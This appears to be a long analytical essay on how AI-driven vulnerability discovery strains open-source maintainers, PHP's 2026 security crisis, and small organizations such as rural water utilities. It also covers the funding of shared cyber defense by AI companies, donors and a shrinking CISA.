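### Attacks, leaks and installation

Researchers and maintainers normally keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For PHP, this meant trusting a growing number of outsiders to keep flaws secret, because the companies that package PHP for their own users needed the patch in advance.

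News of the flaw leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release, when its identification number and that of a related flaw began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, adds that the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws were real, and that the temporary protection recommended in many of the rumors was wrong. The PHP project moved the release a day earlier but could not go faster because distributors were still packaging the patch.

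Early the next day, the software supplier Chainguard released its copy of the fix before everyone else, according to the foundation. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment. The early release protected Chainguard's customers a little sooner but made other PHP users less safe, because attackers could study the fix before those users could install it.

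InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out and three days before the leak. Somebody had presumably found the flaw independently or heard about it early. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

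Most of these attempts seem to have failed. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy computers to observe attackers, recorded over 209,000 attempts between October 21 and October 28. Its report *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) confirms only two successes, both from the same address a week after the patch. Real victims may have fared worse than the decoys. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries. Still, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded on October 30 that mass website hacks had largely not happened.

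This is partly because many operators reacted quickly. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline while they dealt with the problem. Others needed time just to find out what to do. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had been installed.

Many servers may never get a patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might not receive one. Greig reports that an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, or 15%, ran versions that the PHP project no longer updates. The real number may be higher, since the count covers only servers that reveal their version. However, some suppliers still repair old versions for their customers, so an old version is not always vulnerable.

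According to the PHP project's news page, *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), the team went beyond its own rules and also produced minimal fixes for three retired versions, for people who had no supplier to turn to. A small team could probably not have done much more, but each operator still had to find and install the fix, which organizations with the fewest staff are least likely to do.

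Within two days of the October release, details of another flaw in the same family were public. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that the foundation left this one for a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. Users could protect themselves in the meantime by turning off one feature. By November 19 the project had patched seven more critical flaws, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. One of these came from an incomplete repair of the October problem, even though people who knew the code well had worked intensely on it for ten weeks. The team's earlier fear of shipping the wrong fix now looks more reasonable.

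### Thousands of reports and hundreds of patches

PHP is unusual, since few projects matter so much or get so much help in a crisis. Anthropic's figures cover many more projects. The company uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source projects, and publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

The model lists possible flaws. Anthropic passes some to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The maintainers then decide whether and how to fix each problem.

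The table compares the November count with the one in Anthropic's update of May 22.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November reports went to 680 projects, whose maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. The share patched doubled in a little over five months, which is encouraging, but the number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled. As with security spending, the rate of repair can rise while the shortfall grows.

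Anthropic's count has several weaknesses, and most of them make the maintainers look slower than they are. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before the finder makes a flaw public, so many of the reports in the November count were still within the normal time. We can partly correct for this by looking only at the 1,596 reports from before May 22, which were all over five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had addressed these older reports, the maintainers would have dealt with only 39% of them.

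Anthropic also misses some patches, because projects often fix a flaw without announcing it, and the company then has to look for the fix in the code. These missed patches could matter a lot, but maintainers would have patched half of the reported flaws only if Anthropic had missed three out of every four patches.

False alarms also lower the share of reports that get patched, because they leave maintainers nothing to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. If half of those were wrong, the share patched would rise from 12% to about 18%. The checked findings suggest that far fewer than half are wrong, though the outside firms could also have made mistakes. Some real flaws don't need a fix either, for instance because they are in code that attackers can't normally reach.

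Accounting for severity changes the patch rate more. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May maintainers had patched 75 of about 530 flaws that Anthropic estimated to be high or critical, or 14%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 22 patches for about 1,066 reports of less serious flaws, or 2%. Maintainers apparently fix the dangerous flaws first, so the overall share patched understates how much risk they have removed. Even so, 86% of the serious flaws were still open then, most of them presumably because the reports were new.

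The true share is therefore probably above 12%, but it would be a majority only if there were several large errors in the same direction. These counts also track only whether a patch has been released. Anthropic notes that a patch on its list may not be widely installed, as PHP's old servers illustrate.

Maintainers are one bottleneck, and reporting flaws to them is another. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some turned out to be known already, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. If the company hired more firms to check and report its findings, maintainers would get more reports and the share patched might well fall.

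### Private code, Firefox and the effect of paid staff

Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix theirs. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that customers had used its product Claude Security to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since launch, or about 100 a day. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers of the open-source projects in Anthropic's count patched about three a day.

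Anthropic's plausible explanation is that companies repair code they own, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company that finds a flaw in its own payment system can tell its engineers to fix it the next day, without having to persuade anyone outside the company that the flaw is real, and usually without having to consider anyone else's software.

But the comparison is much weaker than the difference in speed suggests. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the companies found, so 2,100 could be most of them or a small fraction. It also did not say how many companies took part. If a thousand did, they fixed only about two flaws each. Nor did it say how serious the flaws were. A company trying a new tool may well start with the easy ones, whereas Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it reports to open-source projects. Anthropic also sells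 Claude Security, so it has good reason to publish a flattering number.

Firefox is a better comparison, because the browser is open source but Mozilla employs engineers to work on it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The 680 projects in Anthropic's November count had released 629 patches, or fewer than one each. Open-source code can therefore be repaired quickly, and the other projects are probably slower because they have nobody whose job is to make repairs.

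Mozilla's figure is also incomplete, because Anthropic's account omits how many possible flaws Mozilla left unaddressed. Mozilla had chosen to test the model and set time aside for what it found, while many of the 680 projects received reports they had not asked for. A browser also contains far more code than a typical library, so a model has more flaws to find. Comparing similar projects with and without paid maintainers, after each had received the same number of reports, would be more informative.

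Repairs to Firefox are also easier to distribute. The browser normally updates itself on users' computers, so Mozilla can deliver a repair almost directly to the people it protects, whereas PHP's developers can only release a patch and ask millions of website operators to install it.

The large companies in Project Glasswing fall between the two. By late May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, about 400 of them found by Cloudflare. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed in total, but the latest release from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. This is some of the best evidence for the demand view, since these companies sell software to many organizations and paid their own engineers to repair it. Customers who install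 the updates benefit even if they have never heard of Glasswing.

The same companies also depend on open-source libraries that they don't own. When one of those libraries has a flaw, even Microsoft has to report it to the maintainers or offer a fix and wait for them to accept it.

### The cost of reading reports

Someone with an AI model can send a report with little effort, but a maintainer has to spend time reading it. In the economists' terms, a careless report is a harmful spillover, because it wastes the maintainer's time rather than the sender's. Maintainers were receiving a flood of poor AI-generated reports before Anthropic began its program. Several told the company they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches.

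Even good reports take time to assess. Anthropic's 5,087 reports come to about seven or eight per project, and Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says that assessing one takes hours to days. If each takes eight hours and a project's only maintainer has four free hours a week, assessing them all would take about 15 weeks. That doesn't include writing patches or answering anyone else's reports. People usually volunteer because they are interested in the program itself, and the maintainer may be less interested in security.

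Much of the PHP security team's work goes into reports that reveal no new vulnerability. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, repeated an earlier report or described something it could not reproduce. There were more than six such reports for each published vulnerability. AI tools now help the team test reports and group those with the same cause, but the foundation says a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

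In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new team for the security of the wider PHP ecosystem, with help from a grant. The team's first tasks included scanning projects with AI and assembling volunteers to help (PHP Foundation, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, 2026). So even a funded effort to handle what AI finds relied partly on unpaid work.

Another approach is to do more of the checking before a maintainer sees anything. In a pilot that GitHub described on its blog in November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of AI findings into 99 checked reports. Maintainers would much rather receive a checked report than a batch of unchecked findings. This approach shifts the work of separating real flaws from false alarms to companies with the resources to do it, but someone else still has to write the patches.

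Checking also takes time, and while a flaw waits for review, an attacker with a similar model might find it, just as several researchers independently made the same discovery in PHP. Anthropic expects many AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, so slowing down reports to suit maintainers is safe only while attackers are also slow to find flaws.

### Whether AI-written fixes will clear the backlog

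Optimists reasonably reply that AI made flaws easy to find and should soon make them easy to fix. Models already write patches. Claude Security, for example, proposes fixes as well as finding flaws, and companies used it for the 2,100 repairs. Models can also catch mistakes before a program is released, so fewer new flaws enter the code. On this view, the unpatched reports are a one-time backlog from properly examining decades of old software.

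Between May and November, the number of patches in Anthropic's count grew more than sixfold, while reports roughly tripled and the list of possible flaws grew by about two-thirds. The backlog averages between six and seven unpatched reports per project. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that pace, a project with an average backlog could finish in about three months if it fixed its flaws one at a time and received no more reports. That estimate is optimistic, because the two-week average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and those are likely to include the hardest ones.

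However, from May 22 to November 2, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic alone and released about three patches a day. They would have had to work more than six times as fast to keep the backlog from growing. AI might well speed them up that much, but Anthropic's figures don't show it yet. Other AI companies and security firms are sending reports too.

How much AI-written patches would help depends on why maintainers are slow. If most flaws are simple mistakes, such as a missing check on input length, a model can write the fix and a test for it, and the maintainer needs only a few minutes to approve them. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are roughly like this. AI could clear a large part of the backlog this way, starting with well-tested projects, where a bad patch would show up quickly.

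The PHP flaw was different because the team already had several possible patches in 2024 but could not decide which would do the least harm. A model could have helped by testing each patch against thousands of extensions, or by rewriting any that would have stopped working. But each extension has its own maintainer, who would have had to review and accept the changes. The fix needed agreement among people who don't work for the same organization, and writing code faster would not have produced that agreement.

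Maintainers of shared software also have good reason to be more careful than a company working on its own code. A company that accepts a faulty AI-written patch breaks its own system and can reverse the change the same day. A faulty patch to PHP could break websites worldwide and lead many of their operators to delay the next update. Better automated tests would reduce this risk, but writing and maintaining them is also shared work that someone has to do.

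Operators then have to install what the maintainers release. After December 31, 2026, the PHP project will stop issuing security fixes for PHP 8.2, the oldest version that received the October patch as a regular release. Websites that still use it will need to upgrade or find a supplier that repairs old versions, however quickly AI can write the patches.

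## Whether organizations that cannot pay are protected

Organizations that are slow to install patches have often escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that AI is removing this protection from trailing-edge organizations, which adopt new defenses late. Optimists reply that these organizations still get decent protection through products and platforms that richer customers pay for. A small water utility is a good test of that reply because it has very little money and a whole town depends on its water.

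### How AI makes small targets worth attacking

Until recently, an attack needed a skilled person at most stages, from choosing the target to moving through its network, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Suppose an attack takes $20,000 worth of a skilled person's time and one victim in ten pays the ransom. A gang that demands $5 million from a bank brings in $500,000 per attack on average. A dental office that could pay at most $50,000 brings in only $5,000 on average, so the gang leaves it alone even if its defenses are terrible. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to $2,000, the bank is about as attractive a target as before, but the dental office becomes a target too because attacking it is now profitable.

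These numbers are invented, but they show why spending little on security could have been sensible for the dentist. A year without an attack also doesn't give anyone a reason to raise the budget.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks easier and less risky to carry out. AI systems can run much of an attack without supervision and coach people who lack the skill. They also hide clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as working hours and reused code, so fewer criminals need to fear arrest.

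AI also gives defenders less time to install patches. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old code, but writing a working attack from it used to take expertise. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who had GPT-4 study the patches for a flaw in a widely used networking library and write an attack. One of the two authors did much the same for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now far behind the best ones. An organization that takes two months to install a patch is in much more danger than it used to be.

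Installing a patch hasn't sped up nearly as much, because somebody has to know that the old system exists and check that the patch won't break it. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax fixed a serious flaw in most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in on May 13, stole records on about 148 million Americans, and went unnoticed for 76 days. An internal audit years earlier had recommended a proper inventory of systems and automatic patching, but the company hadn't followed through.

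Equifax is an odd example of a trailing-edge organization, because it was disorganized but could easily have afforded good security. Murphy and Stone's category includes both organizations that can't pay for security and organizations that could but don't, and the two groups need different remedies. Murphy and Stone want people to be able to sue companies that lose their data through negligence, which might well have led Equifax to improve its security. They accept that the threat of a lawsuit may do little to change smaller organizations, and suggest that governments subsidize security audits for them.

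Murphy and Stone think the extra spending that tends to follow an attack will come too late, because many victims would try to hire the same few experts at once, and modernizing old systems can take years.

### What the argument assumes

Murphy and Stone assume that AI will keep improving and that criminals will obtain models willing to help them. The first assumption has clearly held since they wrote in 2025. The second looks likely too. The consulting firm Deloitte notes that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are spreading rapidly.

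The argument also depends on cheap attacks on small victims being worth carrying out, which is less certain. In 2017, the WannaCry attack spread automatically to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed a two-month-old patch. It collected only about $250,000 in ransom, or roughly a dollar per computer. A gang hoping to live on such returns might give up. But an attack that earns little can still do great harm. WannaCry caused over $4 billion in losses and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day.

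Some attackers don't want money. A government that wants to frighten people may prefer to attack a small town's water plant rather than a bank, and calculations about ransom don't apply to such an attack.

### Who has AI defenses

Surveys that compare AI defenses across organizations of every size are hard to find, so this section relies on partial ones. Even among the large organizations in Gartner's 2025 survey, most weren't yet using generative AI for security.

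Small firms often lacked protections much more basic than AI tools. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The first figure probably understates how many businesses kept their software up to date, because a shop whose laptops update themselves can be well patched without a policy. Still, the main gap between large and small firms in 2025 was probably in basic security rather than in AI.

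The evidence is better for **state governments**. Deloitte (2026) and NASCIO, an association of state technology chiefs, began surveying state security chiefs in late October 2025 and received responses from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. The share who were very or extremely confident that they could protect public data fell from 48% in 2022 to 22%, or about 11 people. *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), Deloitte's press release, gives 26% for protecting the state's information assets. The fall is large on either figure, though confidence can drop because people have learned more about the threat, even if their defenses are no worse.

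These officials seem to have access to AI, since all but one were already using generative AI or planning to. Money and skills are scarcer. About 16% reported budget cuts, compared with none in 2024, and the share who said their staff had the necessary skills fell from 47% to 22%. Yet the share who named a shortage of available professionals as a top-five barrier also fell, from 50% in 2022 to 22%. Deloitte suggests that hiring has become easier but states can't fund the positions. That problem differs somewhat from the shortage of experts that Murphy and Stone describe, and more money would do more to fix it.

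State security chiefs are even more worried about local government and public colleges. The share who were "not very confident" in these organizations' ability to protect public data rose from 35% to 63%. The chiefs are judging from outside, but many share systems with the counties and cities in question. About a fifth of states are moving toward covering such organizations themselves. One state had used federal grants to extend laptop and server protection, training and checks for known flaws to 85% of its local governments.

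Several states are also connecting schools to their monitoring centers. Figures on how many schools or rural hospitals use AI defenses are scarce. Deloitte cites a 2025 report that 82% of K-12 schools had recently experienced a cyber incident, but this figure doesn't show what protection they had.

Over 97% of the 156,000 public **water systems** in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have hardly any IT staff, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute, which offers free security training. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveyed 2,171 water professionals in September and October 2025, and nearly a quarter of small systems reported little or no ability to put security practices in place, according to Smart Cities Dive. The true share is probably higher, because the survey was voluntary and a small utility with nobody to think about security is unlikely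 to fill it in. Most respondents came from larger systems, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*.

### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

In late July 2026, hackers disrupted the controls of water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities. One was Braham, a city of about 1,700 people with two public works employees. An operator noticed the problem, and the city disconnected its plant from the internet, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

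The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they reached the controllers over the open internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes couldn't control it. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. Some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and some had flooding.

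CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that hackers had targeted in July. Many of these attacks did limited damage. Minnesota officials called a community "impacted" if they had confirmed malicious activity there, so its water service may have continued normally (Fortune, 2026).

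The attacks spread mainly because hackers repeat the same method on similar systems. Outside contractors had given several victims similar network setups, and the FBI warns that this may let attackers repeat a success at a contractor's other customers. Neither the FBI nor CISA describes hackers using one utility's computers to break into the next. Other infrastructure operators use the same technology, and NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* quotes an expert who knew of victims outside the water sector. A poorly protected utility therefore endangers both the people who drink its water and other organizations, because attackers can practice on it.

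Harm can also spread through direct connections between organizations. Counties often run part of a state benefit system, for example, so a break-in at a county office can threaten the state's records. This resembles Varian's weakest-link case.

The July attacks show that being small and obscure had already stopped protecting some utilities. They don't show that AI has made small targets worth attacking, since neither agency mentions any use of AI. The hackers may not have wanted money either. US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). AI could increase the danger to small utilities by finding exposed controllers faster and adapting an attack to each one.

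Lack of money wasn't the only cause. CISA says the hackers targeted water systems of all sizes, and that even utilities with mature security should check their connections. Operators, vendors and contractors had installed cellular modems to reach equipment remotely, and some utilities may have had no record of them.

Lack of information wasn't the only cause either. On April 7, more than three months earlier, EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies had warned that Iran-affiliated hackers were disrupting this kind of equipment. The warning was free to everyone, and some utilities probably disconnected their controllers because of it, but over 100 systems were still exposed in July.

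### What reaches a small water utility

The optimists' reply is partly right, and Murphy and Stone accept some of it. People who use Apple's devices benefit from Apple's spending on security, and companies that host their services on Google's computers benefit from Google's. The table describes how far each kind of indirect protection reaches a utility like Braham's. Its entries are judgments based on how the equipment works and on the July attacks.

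| Source of protection | Office computers | Controllers at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults in cloud services | Yes, for email and billing in the cloud | No |
| Automatic updates | Yes, on current laptops and phones | Rarely, and never once the maker ends support |
| Managed services | If somebody pays | If somebody pays and the provider knows about every connection |
| Falling prices | Somewhat | Very little |

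The optimists' case is strongest for cloud services. A utility that rents its email from a large provider doesn't have to install patches for it, whereas the victims of the Microsoft Exchange attack had to install their own. As AI helps the provider find and fix flaws faster, the utility benefits without hiring anyone or even knowing about the fixes.

The controllers, which are the physical devices that open valves and start pumps, get almost none of this. An update at the wrong moment could interrupt the water supply, and even when a fix exists, it may have to pass through several companies. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in a widely used encryption library in 2014, operators of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but users of industrial control systems that contained the same library had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. That took weeks,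 and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Automatic updates would probably not have stopped the July attacks. The FBI's main advice was to take the controllers off the open internet, set strong passwords and restrict which devices could connect to them, all of which somebody has to do at each plant.

**Managed services**, in which an outside company watches the customer's systems, fit a small utility much better because they bring expertise it could never hire. But rural utilities mostly seem to get them when somebody else pays. In August 2026 a rural water association and a group of volunteer hackers opened the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to monitor small utilities at no charge to the utilities. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that such utilities usually have no security experts on staff.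 By late November nearly 100 utilities had contacted the center, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026), and the first were already getting round-the-clock monitoring. About 45,000 community water systems serve small and rural places, so only around 0.2% of them had asked for help. The program was only a few months old, and the share could grow quickly.

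Falling prices offer only limited help to organizations that cannot pay. Murphy and Stone expect tools that write and review code to get cheaper, but a small utility writes no code, so it gains only if its suppliers use the tools. WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience*, from the water sector's information-sharing group, mentions other programs that are already free, from the security company Dragos and others. Somebody still has to set up a free program and respond when it raises an alarm.

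Braham's mayor says that either another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, which depends heavily on state aid that hasn't grown. Security spending also competes with spending on pipes. AWWA (2026) estimates that US drinking water utilities have $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion in critical needs over the next 25 years, which the utilities want to meet while keeping water affordable.

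Even the cheapest fix takes staff time. Disconnecting the plant required no new software, but Braham's employees now have to be inside the building to change anything. That is a considerable burden for two people who also do the rest of the city's public works.

AI might help most as a cheap adviser. An employee could ask a general-purpose model how to put a controller behind a secure gateway, or have it turn CISA's advice into a checklist for the plant. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to keep automatic inventories of an organization's devices, which might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But routine scans may miss the cellular modems because they connect through the phone network, so somebody may have to drive to each pump station to look for them.

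The contractors who installed those modems may be better placed to help than any software vendor. If one contractor used the same setup at 40 utilities, it could design a safer setup once and apply it at all 40, just as the attackers could reuse a single method. New customers would get it by default, but existing customers would need a visit, and a contractor that finished the job years ago may have no contract that pays for one.

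## Whether AI companies, donors and governments fill the gap

Small water utilities and open-source projects often get security help only when someone else chooses to pay for it. In 2026, AI companies, software vendors, banks and charities paid for a good deal of it, while CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was trying to rebuild after losing almost a third of its staff. Companies don't have to contribute to shared defense, so what they give depends heavily on what they get back.

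### When one company pays for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why private parties sometimes fund public goods. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost. The other members then get the good for free.

For example, suppose flaws in a software library will cost its users an expected $20 million in total. A thorough review costs $1 million and halves the remaining expected loss. One cloud provider runs 15% of the servers that use the library, so it bears 15% of the loss.

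| Review | Saves all users together | Saves the cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| Second | $5 million | $750,000 |
| Third | $2.5 million | $375,000 |
| Fourth | $1.25 million | $187,500 |
| Fifth | $625,000 | $93,750 |

The provider pays for the first review, which saves it more than the $1 million cost, and then stops. Four reviews would be worthwhile for the users as a whole. A privileged group therefore gets some of the public good, but usually not enough.

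A bank with 1% of the servers would save only $100,000 from the first review, so it wouldn't pay for any reviews. Twenty such banks would together save $2 million and could split the bill. Olson thought that groups of roughly this size can sometimes organize, because the members notice who hasn't paid. OSERA, the banks' planned alliance, is an attempt to organize such a group.

By this reasoning, the shared software that the largest companies rely on most should attract the most money. A town like Braham, Minnesota, has little reason to expect a sponsor, because no cloud provider loses much when the town's pumps stop.

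The theory fits AI companies less well. Besides the motives Ji and Lohn described (public image and reliance on the same software as everyone else), they have at least two more. Finding thousands of flaws advertises a model, and giving defenders a head start makes it easier to justify selling a model that is good at hacking. These gains could easily be worth more than a donation program costs. But a company probably gets most of the publicity from announcing the program and reporting the first discoveries, and much less from paying someone to review patches two years later.

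### Cash, credits and engineers

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has the clearest figures. According to the Linux Foundation, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used programs. The $4 million in cash is about 4% of the advertised total.

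A credit lets the recipient run Anthropic's models without paying. Maintainers can't use credits to cover living expenses or hire anyone. If Anthropic charges more for its models than they cost to run, the credits also cost it less than their face value. The $100 million is a maximum for the whole program, whose partners include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, all of which could have paid for their own use.

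Credits are most obviously useful for finding flaws, and maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Credits would help more if the models also wrote good patches. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, says Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, was skeptical at first but has since called some AI-generated patches "pretty good."

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) names two OpenAI programs that followed Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. A third OpenAI program, Patch the Planet, gave PHP the time of Calif's security experts, which credits couldn't provide.

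Alpha-Omega pays for people who stay longer than an auditor does. Its Security Engineers in Residence program began in May 2026 and has 26 engineers working in 11 open-source communities, including those behind PHP, Rust and the Linux kernel, according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. Each community's own organization uses an Alpha-Omega grant to hire the engineers. They check reports before a maintainer sees them, help write fixes and handle emergencies, the work maintainers have the least time for. Alpha-Omega expects them to validate, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, but it projected that figure from two-week surveys of the engineers, so it is only a rough guide.

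Companies have also formed coalitions. Poireault counts at least five new ones between May and July 2026:

- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat
- Athena, from the software supplier Chainguard
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation
- OSERA, from FINOS
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, from the chipmaker NVIDIA

Lightwell has $5 billion behind it, more than a thousand times Glasswing's cash donations, but a Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it is meant to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers. Everyone can benefit if Red Hat sends its fixes back to the original projects. Otherwise, Lightwell is closer to a product than a donation. Counting the whole $5 billion as funding for a public good would therefore be a mistake.

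Some companies join because they have found flaws they can't repair. Even banks that could afford to search for flaws have needed outside help to fix them. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, says banks with access to the best AI models came to the company for help with vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix."

The largest philanthropic pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it said it would commit an initial $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to technical work on resilience to AI. It didn't say how it would divide the money between the two or when it would spend it. Even 1% would be $250 million, so the foundation could substantially increase funding for shared defense by itself, but a pledge this broad shouldn't count toward that funding until the foundation makes the grants.

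### Comparing donations with the market

Customers will spend about $62,000 on security in 2026 for every dollar of Glasswing's cash donations. This ratio doesn't show how much more money shared defense needs, because shared work should cost far less than private protection even when fully funded. A thousand banks each have to buy their own monitoring, but one repair to a software library protects all the banks that use it.

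Comparing the donations with the cost of the work is more useful. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects. If a full-time security engineer costs $250,000 a year, hiring one for every project would cost $170 million a year, or less than 0.1% of the security market. Many small projects don't need a full-time engineer, so the true cost might be much lower. Glasswing's $4 million would pay for 16 engineers for a year.

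Monitoring the roughly 45,000 community water systems in small and rural places would cost another $450 million a year at $10,000 each. The salary and the price of monitoring are both guesses, but doubling or halving them would leave the conclusion much the same. Known cash donations fall well short of the cost of the work, and that cost is very small compared with what customers already spend on their own protection.

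### What governments have cut and added

While private funding was growing, the Trump administration was trying to shrink CISA. The agency had about 3,732 funded positions in 2025, and the administration wanted to cut that to 2,649 in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). For 2027, the administration asked for 2,865 positions and a budget of $2.49 billion, according to CISA budget documents cited by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

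Published figures for the proposed 2027 cut vary widely, probably because they use different baselines. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, gives $386 million, while SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump’s fiscal 2027 budget* reports $707 million from one budget document and $361 million from another. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) explains that the administration released its 2027 request 27 days before Congress's 2026 budget for the department became law. The request therefore uses a year of temporary funding as its baseline, so it doesn't show the change from what Congress actually provided. Congress can also reject the request.

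CISA also has fewer people at work than positions on paper. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left by August 2026, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). That implies a remaining staff of 2,000 to 2,300, so even the reduced 2027 budget would probably pay for more people than CISA had that summer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the request would remove 301 vacant positions and 223 from a chemical-safety program whose legal authority had lapsed. Together these equal about 60% of the net reduction of 867. That total therefore exaggerates the further loss to cybersecurity, because most of the loss had already happened when the staff left.

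Other parts of the request would hurt organizations that can't buy help elsewhere. CISA would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities improve their defenses. It would also run as many as 240 fewer penetration tests, a cut of about 60%. In these tests, experts try to break into an organization's systems with its permission. Running fewer of them would save $19.3 million (roughly $80,000 a test), nearly five times Glasswing's cash donations. The agency would partly offset these cuts by adding 53 state coordinators, 50 of them in junior posts.

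It is harder to establish whether the cuts have already made anyone less safe. Greig reports that industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator about "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA. *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar inquiry in June. Most of this evidence comes from the administration's political opponents, and the House Democrats who asked a government watchdog to investigate concede that little is known about the effects. Still, the complaints are what one would expect after an agency loses a third of its staff.

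CISA is trying to hire. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, and the agency was giving priority to its operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The government has meanwhile given CISA more to do. Gold Eagle, the federal initiative on vulnerabilities, is supposed to create a clearinghouse to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. Poireault quotes the White House as saying it will use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government." If so, CISA has to help run a new national system with a much smaller staff.

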